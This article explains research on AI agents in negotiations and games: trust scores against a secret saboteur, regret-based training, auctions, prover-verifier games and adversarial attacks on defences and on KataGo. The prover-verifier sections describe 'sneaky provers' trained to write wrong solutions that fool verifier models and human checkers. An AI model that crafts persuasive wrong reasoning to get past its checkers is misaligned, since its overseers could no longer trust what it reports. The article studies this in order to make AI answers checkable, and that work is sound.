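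Five agents negotiate the terms of a project, such as its budget and location, and a deal passes if four of them accept it. Each agent has a private minimum. One agent is a saboteur that secretly tries to prevent a deal. The same five agents play 20 games, each about a new project. After each game, every agent gives each of the others a trust score between 0 and 1, and only these scores carry over to the next game.

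In the main setting, the agents identified the saboteur quickly, giving it the lowest score in 82.5 to 100% of cases by the fifth game. The table shows how often they reached a deal in a second setting, where one of the four honest agents was a hard bargainer that held out for more than its minimum. In this second setting, the agents chose their own criteria for trust. Each figure comes from 200 games.

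| Condition | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% | 36.5% |
| Trust scores, no guidance | 45.0% | 48.5% |
| Trust scores with guidance on using them | 68.5% | 52.5% |
| Guidance, but every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% | 31.0% |
| Guidance, but random scores | 55.5% | 33.5% |

The scores made no difference for Grok until the prompt explained how to use them when proposing and voting. The rate of agreement then rose by 23 percentage points, and the honest agents' average surplus rose by 45%, so the extra deals were worth having. Guidance with random scores raised agreement by 10 points, which could be chance, and the real scores added another 13.

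The 23 points are the best result in the study. In the main setting, which had two hard bargainers, the same repair gave Grok 12 points and Gemini none. Gemini's 12-point gain from scores without guidance, in the table above, could also be due to chance.

To check whether guidance helped only by producing better scores, Sarker and colleagues gave guided Grok agents the scores that unguided agents had formed. In the setting with one hard bargainer, agreement still rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, depending on how the agents calculated trust. The unguided agents therefore had useful information but didn't act on it, and instructions can correct that fault.

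Many negotiations failed by one vote. A deal that the saboteur rejects can pass only if every other agent accepts it, yet a hard bargainer often rejected deals that met every honest agent's minimum. Agents noticed that they were casting the deciding vote in only 0.8% of these cases. A prompt could explain when an agent's vote is decisive, although the study didn't test that change separately.

Increasing trust is the wrong repair for some models. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning reached a deal in 99.5% of games, but in about two thirds of its results an agent accepted less than its own minimum. That model needs a program that compares each offer with the agent's minimum and blocks any that fall below it.

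Software can also do the remembering. In one of the study's three scoring methods, the model only counts good and bad acts, and a formula turns the counts into a score. In its simplest form, the score after *g* good and *b* bad acts is:

$$\text{trust} = \frac{g+1}{g+b+2}$$

A supplier with no record scores 0.5, and one with six good deliveries and two bad ones scores 0.7. In the purchasing game, a large order pays off only if the chance of good parts is above 43%, so a company might tell its agent to place a large order whenever a supplier's score is above 0.43.

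A supplier who worked out this rule could exploit it by shipping good parts for four months and cheap parts for the next six. The score would never fall below 0.45 before an order, so the agent would place ten large orders, and the supplier would make $4,200 and the company $600. A supplier can never make more than $3,200 from the agent that copies the last delivery. Giving recent deliveries more weight, as Sarker and colleagues do, makes the score fall faster, but any such rule still needs testing against an opponent trained to exploit it.

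### Regret and what it limits

When a model keeps choosing badly despite clear instructions, a developer can train it. Training needs a measure of how badly the model played, and regret is a common one. It is the gap between what the best single action would have earned over *T* rounds and what the model earned:

$$R_T = \max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a,b_t)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t,b_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the model's action in round $t$, $b_t$ is the opponent's, and $u$ is the model's payoff. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors throws rock eight times in ten rounds, and paper and scissors once each. Always throwing paper would have earned 7 points. If the model earned 4, its regret is 3, or 0.3 per round.

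Low regret limits what an opponent can take in a zero-sum game, for the following reasons:

1. Some mixed strategy earns at least the value of the game, *v*, in an average round, whatever the opponent does.
2. The best single action in hindsight earned at least as much as that mix, because a mix earns a weighted average of what its actions earn.
3. The model earned the best action's total minus its regret, so its average is at least $v - R_T/T$.

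In rock-paper-scissors *v* is 0, so a model whose average regret is 0.3 a round loses at most 0.3 a round on average. Over a long series, the growth of total regret matters most. If total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, it reaches 300 after 1,000 rounds, and the model can still lose up to 0.3 a round. If it grows with the square root of the number of rounds, it reaches only 30, and the model can lose at most 0.03 a round. A no-regret player is one whose average regret shrinks towards zero against every possible sequence of payoffs.

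Regret differs from exploitability because it counts missed winnings as well as losses. The model that throws rock half the time loses an average of 0.25 a round to an opponent who always throws paper, but its regret is 1.25 a round, because scissors would have won every round.

Regret can also be a bad training target when cooperation leads to a higher score. Suppose a model cooperates with a tit-for-tat opponent for ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and scores 30 points. Defecting against the same ten cooperative moves would have scored 50, so the model's regret is 20. But this calculation holds the opponent's moves fixed. Tit-for-tat would have retaliated, and constant defection would have scored only 14. Training on regret would therefore teach this model to defect and score lower. A model that deals repeatedly with the same partners should instead be trained on its total payoff over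 whole games.

### Where language models had low regret

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured the regret of GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B. In each round, the prompt listed each action's losses so far, and the model replied with a probability for each action. The prompt didn't mention regret.

The models mostly did well, with average regret falling over time when costs were random, when costs followed a steady or wavelike trend, and when the models played repeated games against one another. GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than standard no-regret algorithms, while GPT-3.5 and the open models did worse. One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma, where low regret means mostly defecting, so low regret in that game isn't clearly desirable.

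Over 500 rounds, GPT-4o received only the total cost of each action instead of the full history. When costs were random, doubling the number of rounds multiplied its regret by about 1.8. The figure was about 1.5 for follow-the-regularised-leader, a standard algorithm that favours the actions with the best record without fully committing to one. In a separate test where costs followed a pattern, GPT-4 did much worse with totals than with the full history. Totals leave out the order of events, so an agent facing a supplier who changes behaviour may need the full history.

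GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo failed on two sequences designed to be hard. In one, the action with the lower loss alternated every round, with some noise in the losses. A player who chooses whichever action did better in the last round is then wrong every time. GPT-4 had identified the pattern when the alternation was exact, but it failed when noise was added.

In the other sequence, each round's losses were set after GPT-4 gave its probabilities, with a loss of 10 for the action it favoured and 0 for the other. A model that always puts 80% on its favourite loses 8 a round on average. The two losses add up to 10 each round, so the better fixed action loses at most 5 a round on average, and the model's regret averages at least 3 a round, however long the game lasts. To reduce its regret, the model has to keep its probabilities close to even. In both tests, Park and colleagues couldn't rule out that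 GPT-4's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Training on regret

Ordinary supervised training needs a correct action for each situation. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026), for example, describes fine-tuning on demonstrations from an optimal strategy, which the developer must already know. The regret loss that Park and colleagues proposed in 2024 doesn't need correct actions. A program generates a sequence of payoffs, the model plays through it, and the program then calculates the model's regret from the payoffs. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce that regret.

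Because an opponent will look for the worst case, the loss can give more weight to the sequences with the most regret. One version, for sequences with regrets $R_1, R_2, \dots$, is:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\sum_j R_j\, e^{kR_j}}{\sum_j e^{kR_j}}$$

If two sequences have regrets of 2 and 4, the loss is 3 when *k* is 0, 3.76 when *k* is 1, and almost 4 when *k* is 3. A high *k* makes training concentrate on the model's worst result.

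The experiments used the loss to train small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, that took numbers as input instead of text. Their regret was about as low as the standard algorithm's on both sequences where GPT-4 failed. In randomly generated repeated games, however, GPT-4 had lower regret than the trained networks. The loss can therefore teach a small network to avoid GPT-4's mistakes, but the experiments didn't repair GPT-4 itself.

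A language model is harder to train this way because it writes its decision one sampled word at a time, which makes it difficult to trace regret back to the weights. Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, used a simpler method:

1. The model plays the same scenario several times, writing out its reasoning.
2. A program calculates the regret of each run and keeps the runs with the least.
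3. The model trains to reproduce those runs, including the reasoning.
4. The process repeats with the updated model.

They applied it to Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-4o mini. The table shows Gemma's regret over 50 rounds after training on 25-round games with payoffs from the same three sources. Each figure for Gemma comes from 50 runs.

| Payoffs | Measure | Original Gemma | Trained Gemma | Standard algorithm |
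|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (bell curve) | Average | 20.6 | 20.5 | 28.0 |
| | Worst run | 137.2 | 93.1 | 49.7 |
| Uniform | Average | 28.5 | 12.1 | 38.9 |
| | Worst run | 227.5 | 122.5 | 55.0 |
| Wavelike trend | Average | 18.0 | 13.3 | 12.3 |
| | Worst run | 186.8 | 139.8 | 54.3 |

Training clearly lowered average regret for two of the three kinds of payoff, and it lowered regret in the worst run for all three. The trained model had lower average regret than the standard algorithm on two kinds of payoff, but its worst runs still had around twice the regret of the algorithm's worst runs or more. This matters because an opponent would aim for the worst case.

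The evidence is weaker for bandit tasks, where the model sees only the payoff of the action it chose. Gemma and Qwen had somewhat lower regret after training, but for both models the difference in final regret could have been due to chance. Training on the runs with the least regret could also teach a model to stop exploring too soon, because a run that immediately settles on the best action by luck has no regret. The trained models did not show this problem. They were less likely than the originals to permanently abandon the best action early in the game.

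Gemma's payoffs followed preset patterns that didn't change in response to its choices, so these results don't show that training makes a language model harder to exploit.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train models on their own written reasoning, with the payoffs as the reward. In bandit tasks and tic-tac-toe, the models explored more and acted more consistently on what they knew. This training suits a model that forms a correct belief but then takes a losing action.

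Ordinary regret also misses some bad habits. Suppose an opponent throws rock for five rounds and then paper for five. The model answers with five papers, then two scissors, two rocks and one paper, and earns 5 points. Always throwing paper, the best single choice, would also have earned 5, so the model's regret is 0. But if it had thrown scissors each time it threw rock, it would have earned 4 more points. Swap regret is the most a player could have gained by consistently replacing each action with another.

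*Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (Park and Ozdaglar, 2026) turns swap regret into a training loss. Using swap regret instead of ordinary regret affects how several trained models would behave together. The difference can be explained with a mediator who privately recommends an action to each player. If every player has low ordinary regret, their average play approaches a state in which nobody gains by ignoring the mediator and always playing one action. If every player has low swap regret, nobody gains by disobeying any particular recommendation either, so this state is more stable. The proofs cover a one-layer network and show only that training could settle on the desired behaviour, not that it will reach it.

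### Limits on the agent and its messages

A rule can limit the damage from some weaknesses without making the agent a better negotiator. In the earlier negotiation over an item worth $100, an agent that believed a false claim paid $85 when it could have paid $70. If the software blocks any purchase above $75, this seller has to come down to $75 to make the sale, and the user's surplus rises from $15 to $25 even though the agent still believes the claim. But the limit also blocks a purchase from an honest seller who can't go below $80, which would have given the user a surplus of $20. A company can set the limit from its past prices.

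*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tests rules that apply to both sides. Agents exchange offers in a fixed format, and a program checks every message before delivering it. The program returns to the sender any message that breaks a rule, such as one that changes the deadline set at the start. A seller therefore can't move the official deadline, but it can still invent a rival buyer in ordinary language without the program detecting it.

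In the test, two agents divided 100 units of each of two goods. One agent valued the first good twice as much as the second, and the other agent had the opposite preference. Giving each agent all of its preferred good produces the most total value, and splitting both goods evenly produces 75% of that. Each figure below comes from 30 negotiations, and the value figures cover only completed deals.

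| Model | Measure | Free conversation | Fixed format | Fixed format with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reached agreement | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| | Share of possible value | 75% | 76% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Reached agreement | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| | Share of possible value | 76% | 84% | 83% |

Agreement reached 100% in the fixed format, but there was little room to improve. When the researchers read Llama 3.1's three failed conversations, they found that two were agreements their program had missed, so the true rate was already about 97%. The checks didn't raise agreement further, but they made the results more consistent, especially for Llama 3.1. Most deals were still closer to an even split than to the best deal. In a harder task, where three agents divided five jobs, only 1 of 24 attempts succeeded.

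### Rules that make honesty pay

A rule can also change the payoffs so that lying is no longer worthwhile. In Lei and colleagues' market, for example, sellers lose a deposit if a buyer proves their claim false. A seller made $2 more per unit by cheating than by honestly selling high-quality items, so if buyers prove half of the false claims, a deposit above $4 per unit makes honesty more profitable on average.

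Auctions can remove the reason to lie without requiring a deposit. In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three bidders value an item at $40, $65 and $90 and bid those amounts. The third bidder wins, pays $65 and gains $25.

No bidder can do better by lying. If the third bidder bids $70 or $100, she still wins and pays $65. If she bids $60, she loses the auction and misses out on the $25 gain. The bidder who values the item at $65 could win by bidding $95, but he would pay $90 and lose $25. A player's bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay, and an honest bid wins exactly when the price is below the player's value. The auction is therefore strategy-proof, meaning that honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the others do.

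*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* ran this auction 30 times with each model, using the same three values. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was $90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B's winning bid was $90 only once, and its bids ranged from $75 to $100. An early version of the experiment made Scout look less truthful because the program recorded the first number in its reply as the bid, but Scout gave its bid at the end.

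The item went to the right bidder in all 60 auctions, so a company that checked only the outcome would have missed the difference. Llama 3.1's errors did no visible harm because the next-highest value was far below its bids. If a rival had bid $80, a bid of $75 would have lost the item and missed a $10 gain. If a rival had bid $95, a bid of $100 would have won the item at a $5 loss.

### Why a guarantee may not hold for a language model

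The proof shows that honest bidding is the best choice, but not that a particular player will make it. Economists usually also assume that players are rational and look for the strategy that earns the most. A language model generates a bid from patterns in its training, and it may shade the bid because people do that in other auctions, or because it samples a slightly different number. The experiment tested two fairly small models with one set of values, so it can't show how common the problem is, but it does show that replacing the model can change how honestly an agent bids while the rules stay the same.

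The proof also assumes that bidders know what the item is worth to them. Suppose a seller's message convinces an agent that a $90 item is worth $110. The agent bids $110, its honest estimate, and beats a rival's bid of $95. It pays $95, so its user loses $5. The rules that protect bidders from one another's bids don't protect a model from false information about what the item is worth.

Finally, the proof covers a single auction in which the other bids are real. A dishonest seller could enter a fake bid of $89 and raise the winner's price from $65 to $89. The checking program can confirm that the winner paid the second-highest bid, but not that the bid came from a real buyer.

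A company can avoid some of these problems by giving the model less to decide. In a second-price auction, the best bid is what the item is worth to the user, so ordinary software can submit it without the model. The model would then only help estimate that value, and the company could compare its estimates with what similar items have sold for.

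## Training models to give answers a checker can verify

A company can compare a model's price estimate with past sales, but it has no such record for many other answers. For those, it depends on a checker, such as an employee or a cheaper model, to read the model's reasoning and accept or reject the answer. Training the model to get the checker's approval creates a new weakness, because a persuasive wrong answer can receive a higher reward than a correct answer that is hard to follow.

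Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) produced this failure on purpose in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They rewarded a large model only for the score that a much smaller model gave its solutions to school mathematics problems, and kept training until fewer than 20% of the solutions were correct.

### The prover-verifier game

The repair method comes from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Two networks play a game about a yes-or-no question. The verifier, which is limited but trusted, tries to answer correctly. The prover, which is more powerful, sends the verifier one message and tries to make it answer "yes", whether or not that is correct.

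In one experiment, the question was whether a small image contained a plus sign of a certain colour. The verifier could examine only part of the image, so the prover sent coordinates telling it where to look. A good verifier needs two properties:

- Completeness: when the answer is "yes", some prover can convince the verifier. Here, the prover can point to the plus sign.
- Soundness: when the answer is "no", no prover can get a "yes". Here, no coordinates make the verifier accept an image without the right plus sign.

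A verifier that always answers "yes" is complete but not sound, and one that always answers "no" is sound but not complete.

Whether training can achieve both properties depends on who commits to a strategy first. Suppose half the questions have the answer "yes", and the prover loses $-\ln p$ points, where $p$ is the probability the verifier gives to "yes". If the prover commits first, the verifier can learn how much each message reveals and respond accordingly.

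| What the prover's messages reveal | Verifier's probability of "yes" | Prover's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always 50% | 0.69 |
| A strong hint | 90% for half the messages, 10% for the rest | 1.20 |
| Almost everything | 99% for half the messages, 1% for the rest | 2.31 |

Informative messages hurt the prover more on the "no" questions than they help it on the "yes" questions, so its best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing. The verifier then has to guess. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone".

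If the verifier commits first, it can adopt a rule that accepts only genuine proofs, and the prover then does best by supplying them whenever they exist. Anil and colleagues prove that in this version, the players are in equilibrium exactly when the verifier's rule is complete and sound. This result requires the verifier to choose its rule before it sees the question. Otherwise it could choose "always answer yes" for a question whose answer is "yes" and ignore the prover. If both players commit at the same time, there is still an equilibrium with a complete and sound rule, but there is also one in which the verifier ignores every message.

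The theorem also restricts the players' strategies. For example, the prover must always send the same message for the same question. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, prove that without these restrictions, an equilibrium of the game may not be a reliable protocol, and vice versa.

In the plus-sign experiment, Anil and colleagues froze the finished verifier and trained the prover further against it. The verifier scored 1.0 for resisting false proofs, and 0.99 when an optimiser searched directly for convincing messages. A verifier trained with a prover that only ever helped it scored 0, although it looked just as good at accepting true cases. (The paper calls this score both precision and specificity. Only specificity, the share of "no" cases that the verifier rejects, is compatible with a score of 0.)

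### Training rounds with a helpful and a sneaky prover

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to language models from the GPT-4 family. Their verifier estimates whether a written solution is correct, and in the main experiment it had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. One large model plays two provers, depending on its instructions. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover should write wrong solutions that convince it. Each round has three steps:

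1. Train a new verifier on solutions with known right answers, half of them correct and half wrong. In the first round, all the solutions come from the original prover.
2. Train a new prover against that verifier in both roles.
3. Add the new prover's solutions to the mix that will train the next verifier.

The prover and verifier start each round from their original weights, so earlier rounds affect later ones only through the verifier's training examples. The two models also train on different problems.

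The prover's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for the same problem and role. The table shows the rewards for four example solutions that score 2 points above, 1 point above, 1 point below and 2 points below that average.

| Solution | Score compared with average | Reward as helpful prover | Reward as sneaky prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong | +1 | −1 | +1 |
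| Correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover loses a point for a correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing, as in the third row, so it learns to write solutions the verifier can follow. In the theory, however, any correct solution should earn the helpful prover more than any wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the theory, but the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool with it.

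Like the trained opponents in earlier sections, the sneaky prover looks for whatever the verifier gets wrong. Retraining the verifier on the prover's wrong solutions is the repair, and the next sneaky prover has to look for a different flaw. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from round one correctly reaches 5 × 9 but gives the product as 36. One from round three calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Every multiplication in the round-three solution is right, so a checker has to compare it with the question to find the mistake.

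Kirchner and colleagues tested the repair by training separate sneaky provers, with three different rewards, against the verifier from each round. Later verifiers took longer to fool. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding against the smaller verifier until the fifth and last round.

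A verifier can also appear to improve by learning to recognise the sneaky prover's style instead of its mistakes. To test for this, the researchers trained a very small classifier to tell the two provers' solutions apart. Its accuracy was almost perfect by the end of the first round but close to chance throughout the last, so the later verifiers had to rely on something other than obvious differences in style. When the reward was closer to the theory, the two styles stayed easy to tell apart, which may be why the verifier trained with it didn't improve steadily.

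The size of the verifier also matters. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak solutions. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. The researchers don't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both cases.

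### Human checkers and the accuracy cost

Training against a small verifier is meant to make answers easier for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, and excluded four who did no better than chance. They used only problems for which they had both a correct and a wrong solution, which removed about a third of the problems in each round.

Training the prover only to get the right answer made its solutions much harder to judge. According to OpenAI, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still correct.

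In the prover-verifier game, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged its solutions about as accurately as the original model's, and the helpful prover solved many more problems than that model. Kirchner and colleagues plot these results but don't give the percentages.

The contractors got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds, which suggests that the flaws that fool a small model also fool people. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot study with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over about a month. Tiredness could explain the decline, although practice should have improved their judgment.

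The helpful prover's answers were easier to check, but OpenAI reports that it gained only half as much accuracy as a model trained on correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%, which implies that the original model solved about 40% of the problems. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax. They suggest that a single model may lose too much accuracy because the same text has to serve as both its working and its explanation.

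### Letting a second model write the explanation

Kim and Lee divide this work between two models. A solver trains only to get the right answer and then stays fixed. A translator rewrites its solution into a form that is easier to check. The game has three players:

- The faithful translator keeps the solver's answer and tries to convince the verifier.
- The sneaky translator receives the right answer and tries to write a convincing argument for a wrong one.
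- The verifier tries to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

They prove that if the verifier commits first, the players are in equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound. The main steps for an equilibrium are as follows:

1. A perfect verifier would make no errors on the solutions it receives, so a verifier that moves first must also make none.
2. It must therefore accept every correct solution from the faithful translator, which is completeness.
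3. If it gave any credit to some wrong solution, the sneaky translator could gain by sending that solution, so the players wouldn't be in equilibrium. This gives soundness.
4. A translator that changed the solver's answer could gain by restoring it, so it must be faithful.

Completeness guarantees less here than in Kirchner and colleagues' version, because the solver can be wrong, and the verifier should then reject a faithful translation of its answer. Even at equilibrium, the game reveals the solver's mistakes but does not correct them.

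In the experiment, Llama 2 7B was the solver and translator, and Qwen2 1.5B was the verifier. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 7B | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. But a translator that simply copied the solver's text would also have preserved accuracy, so this result doesn't show that the solutions became easier to check. The evidence that they did is limited. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the second round's verifier than the first's, and the faithful translations generally became shorter and better organised. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people.

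The ordinary game may also have done unusually badly in this comparison. Its prover kept only about a quarter of the gain from training for correctness, compared with half in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment. Kim and Lee point out that the prover had to write its proof without first working out the problem, which could be another main cause of its low score. The theorem also doesn't exactly match their training, because in the theorem the faithful translator gains by convincing the verifier even when the solver is wrong, whereas in training it always loses points in that case.

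### The consensus game

The methods above need many problems with known answers and a great deal of training. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) leaves the model unchanged. Asking a model for an answer and asking it whether a proposed answer is correct often give conflicting results, so the method looks for an answer on which the two agree.

The game has two players, a generator and a judge. A coin toss selects "correct" or "incorrect". The generator sees the result and picks an answer from a fixed list. The judge sees only that answer and guesses the result of the toss. Both players score a point if the judge is right, so they gain by agreeing on which answers mean "correct".

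They could agree on nonsense. For the question of where Barack Obama was born, the generator could say "Nairobi" for "correct" and "Honolulu" for "incorrect", and a judge that read the answers this way would always score. Jacob and colleagues therefore penalise each player for moving away from the model's original probabilities. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the generator's best reply to the judge is:

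$$\pi_G(y\mid v)\;\propto\;\pi_G^{(1)}(y\mid v)\;e^{\pi_D(v\mid y)/(2\lambda)}$$

Here $y$ is the answer, $v$ is the coin toss, $\pi_G^{(1)}$ is the generator's starting probability and $\pi_D$ is the judge's probability. The judge's best reply has the same form with the roles swapped. Jacob and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1, which makes the exponent five times the other player's probability.

Suppose the only choices are Honolulu and Chicago. The model gives Honolulu 40% and Chicago 60% when asked for a correct answer, and gives each 50% when asked for an incorrect one. As judge, it rates Honolulu 80% likely to be correct and Chicago 40%. The generator's first reply gives Honolulu a weight of 0.4 × e<sup>5 × 0.8</sup> = 21.8 and Chicago a weight of 0.6 × e<sup>5 × 0.4</sup> = 4.4. Honolulu's share therefore rises to 83%.

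| Probability | At the start | After one reply each | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator picks Honolulu when told "correct" | 40% | 83% | 99% |
| Generator picks Honolulu when told "incorrect" | 50% | 12% | 1% |
| Judge rates Honolulu correct | 80% | 99% | over 99% |
| Judge rates Chicago correct | 40% | 2% | under 1% |

The actual procedure takes 5,000 small steps, and each player replies to the other's average play so far, as in fictitious play. This adds about 0.2 seconds of computing per question.

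The final 99% measures agreement, not the chance that the answer is right. With these numbers, the reverse agreement, in which Chicago means "correct", is also an equilibrium despite the penalty. The procedure settles on Honolulu because of where it starts. If both ways of asking had favoured Chicago, it would have settled on Chicago with similar confidence.

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA 7B and 13B, two small models from 2023. The table compares it with three simpler ways of choosing an answer. The contrast method favours answers that the model is more likely to give when asked for a correct answer than when asked for an incorrect one.

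| Test | Model | Ask for an answer | Contrast | Judge alone | Consensus game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 7B | 47.3% | 56.5% | 42.7% | 58.3% |
| RACE High (reading) | 13B | 47.9% | 58.9% | 55.1% | 62.8% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 7B | 30.4% | 30.5% | 40.4% | 39.9% |
| HHH (helpful and harmless answers) | 13B | 60.2% | 57.9% | 69.2% | 61.1% |

On the first two tests, the contrast method alone produced most of the improvement, and the game added two to four points. On the other two, the judge alone did as well or better. On school mathematics, where the model wrote 20 solutions to each problem, the 13B model scored 23.0% with the consensus game and 22.5% with a simple majority vote, a difference within the noise.

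### Beyond school mathematics

The consensus game has results in several subjects, but they come from choosing between listed answers, and it doesn't make answers easier for a person to check. The prover-verifier game has been tested less outside mathematics. Hammond and Adam-Day apply it to checking whether a program meets its written specification. They also let the verifier question the prover over several rounds, which in theory lets the verifier settle harder problems than it could with a single message.

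Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, used a similar exchange without training the models. One language model, the prover, defended an answer while another, the verifier, questioned it. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. The answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest only for some tasks and pairs of models. In two further tests, the researchers told the prover to defend a wrong answer, and the verifier rejected most of these defences. The experiments show how current methods of questioning perform on hard material, but not whether training a model in the game would help there.

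### Two objections

A verifier learns to reject only the kinds of wrong answer that its sneaky provers discover. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are far from complete and that they know of no simple way to test a verifier against every possible sneaky prover. They reply that perfect robustness is unrealistic for people as well as models, and that successful attacks took more training as the rounds went on. Anil and colleagues also concede that a false proof could exist and simply be hard to find.

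Some tasks allow a guarantee that doesn't depend on which provers the verifier has encountered. In Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's example, a conference organiser checks randomly chosen requirements of a schedule against fixed records. If the schedule breaks one requirement in ten, 22 random checks will find a problem 90% of the time, however cleverly the model defends it. If it breaks one in a thousand, they will find a problem only 2% of the time. Extra checks also create more chances to reject a good schedule by mistake. A person who makes a mistake on 2% of checks would pass a perfect schedule through all 22 only 64% of the time.

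The second objection is that an answer can be easy to check and still be wrong. People may also accept a clear explanation too readily. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc cite a 2024 fact-checking study in which explanations from a language model helped people check claims faster but led them to accept convincing errors. The prover-verifier game is designed to prevent this by rewarding the helpful prover only for solutions that are both correct and convincing. This requires known answers, which OpenAI had for every training problem. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained to write checkable solutions in subjects with known answers will also do so for questions without them, but they couldn't test this with their single dataset.

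A clear solution may also differ from the process that produced the answer, especially when a separate translator writes it. Kirchner and colleagues treat clarity and faithfulness to that process as separate goals. Their method aims to let a reader judge whether a solution is correct, and they argue that in high-stakes uses this matters more than knowing how the model reached it. That is reasonable for a mathematics problem, where the written steps are enough to establish the answer. It is less reassuring for a purchasing agent that recommends a supplier, because an accurate justification can still leave out the reason for the choice.

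## Checking that a repair holds against a new opponent

A repaired model almost always does better against the opponent used to repair it. If a company trains its purchasing agent to ignore invented deadlines, a seller who invents deadlines will stop profiting from them, and the measured manipulation cost will fall. But the next seller faces the agent after its training has ended, so she can try a deadline, see that it fails, and claim instead that a safety recall has made the cheaper part unavailable. If that works, the company loses money again even though the agent still passes the old test.

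A repair can fail against a new opponent because the developer has to settle the model's behaviour before the opponent chooses how to attack it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers could defeat 12 published defences by adapting to each one, though most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

### Five repairs to a Go program

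KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. It isn't a language model, but researchers have attacked it, repaired it and attacked it again several times, recording the results at each stage.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary, a program whose only aim was to beat the Go program KataGo, by having it play against a frozen copy. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. The researchers added a rule against early passing, and that adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and captured the whole ring. The new adversary won over 97% of its games against the unpatched KataGo at a superhuman setting, but it lost to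 human amateurs because it had learned to exploit a flaw in KataGo, not to play Go well.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this repair and two others. The second repair was to train KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds, and the third was to train a new Go program with a different type of neural network. The table shows how often each repaired program lost to an earlier adversary and to one trained after the repair. The last column gives the amount of search in games against the new adversary, which is roughly how many positions the program examined before each move.

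| Repair | Earlier adversary's wins | New adversary's wins | Search per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0% | 95.7% | 4,096 |
| Practice from ring positions, by May 2023 | 0% | 47% | 4,096 |
| More of this practice, by December 2023 | 0% | 91% | 512 |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | A few percent | 81% | 512 |
| Different type of network | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 |

A developer who looked only at the second column would have declared every repair a success. The new adversaries also needed fairly little computing. The one that won 91% of its games used 6% as much as KataGo's training, and the one that won 81% used less than 5%.

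Most of the new adversaries still attacked rings of stones, but varied the ring's size or the stones inside it. Human players find all these versions about equally easy to handle, so KataGo had apparently learned to deal with particular rings rather than rings in general. The adversary that won 91% of its games exploited a separate flaw, in which KataGo gave away two stones and the rules then stopped it from recapturing.

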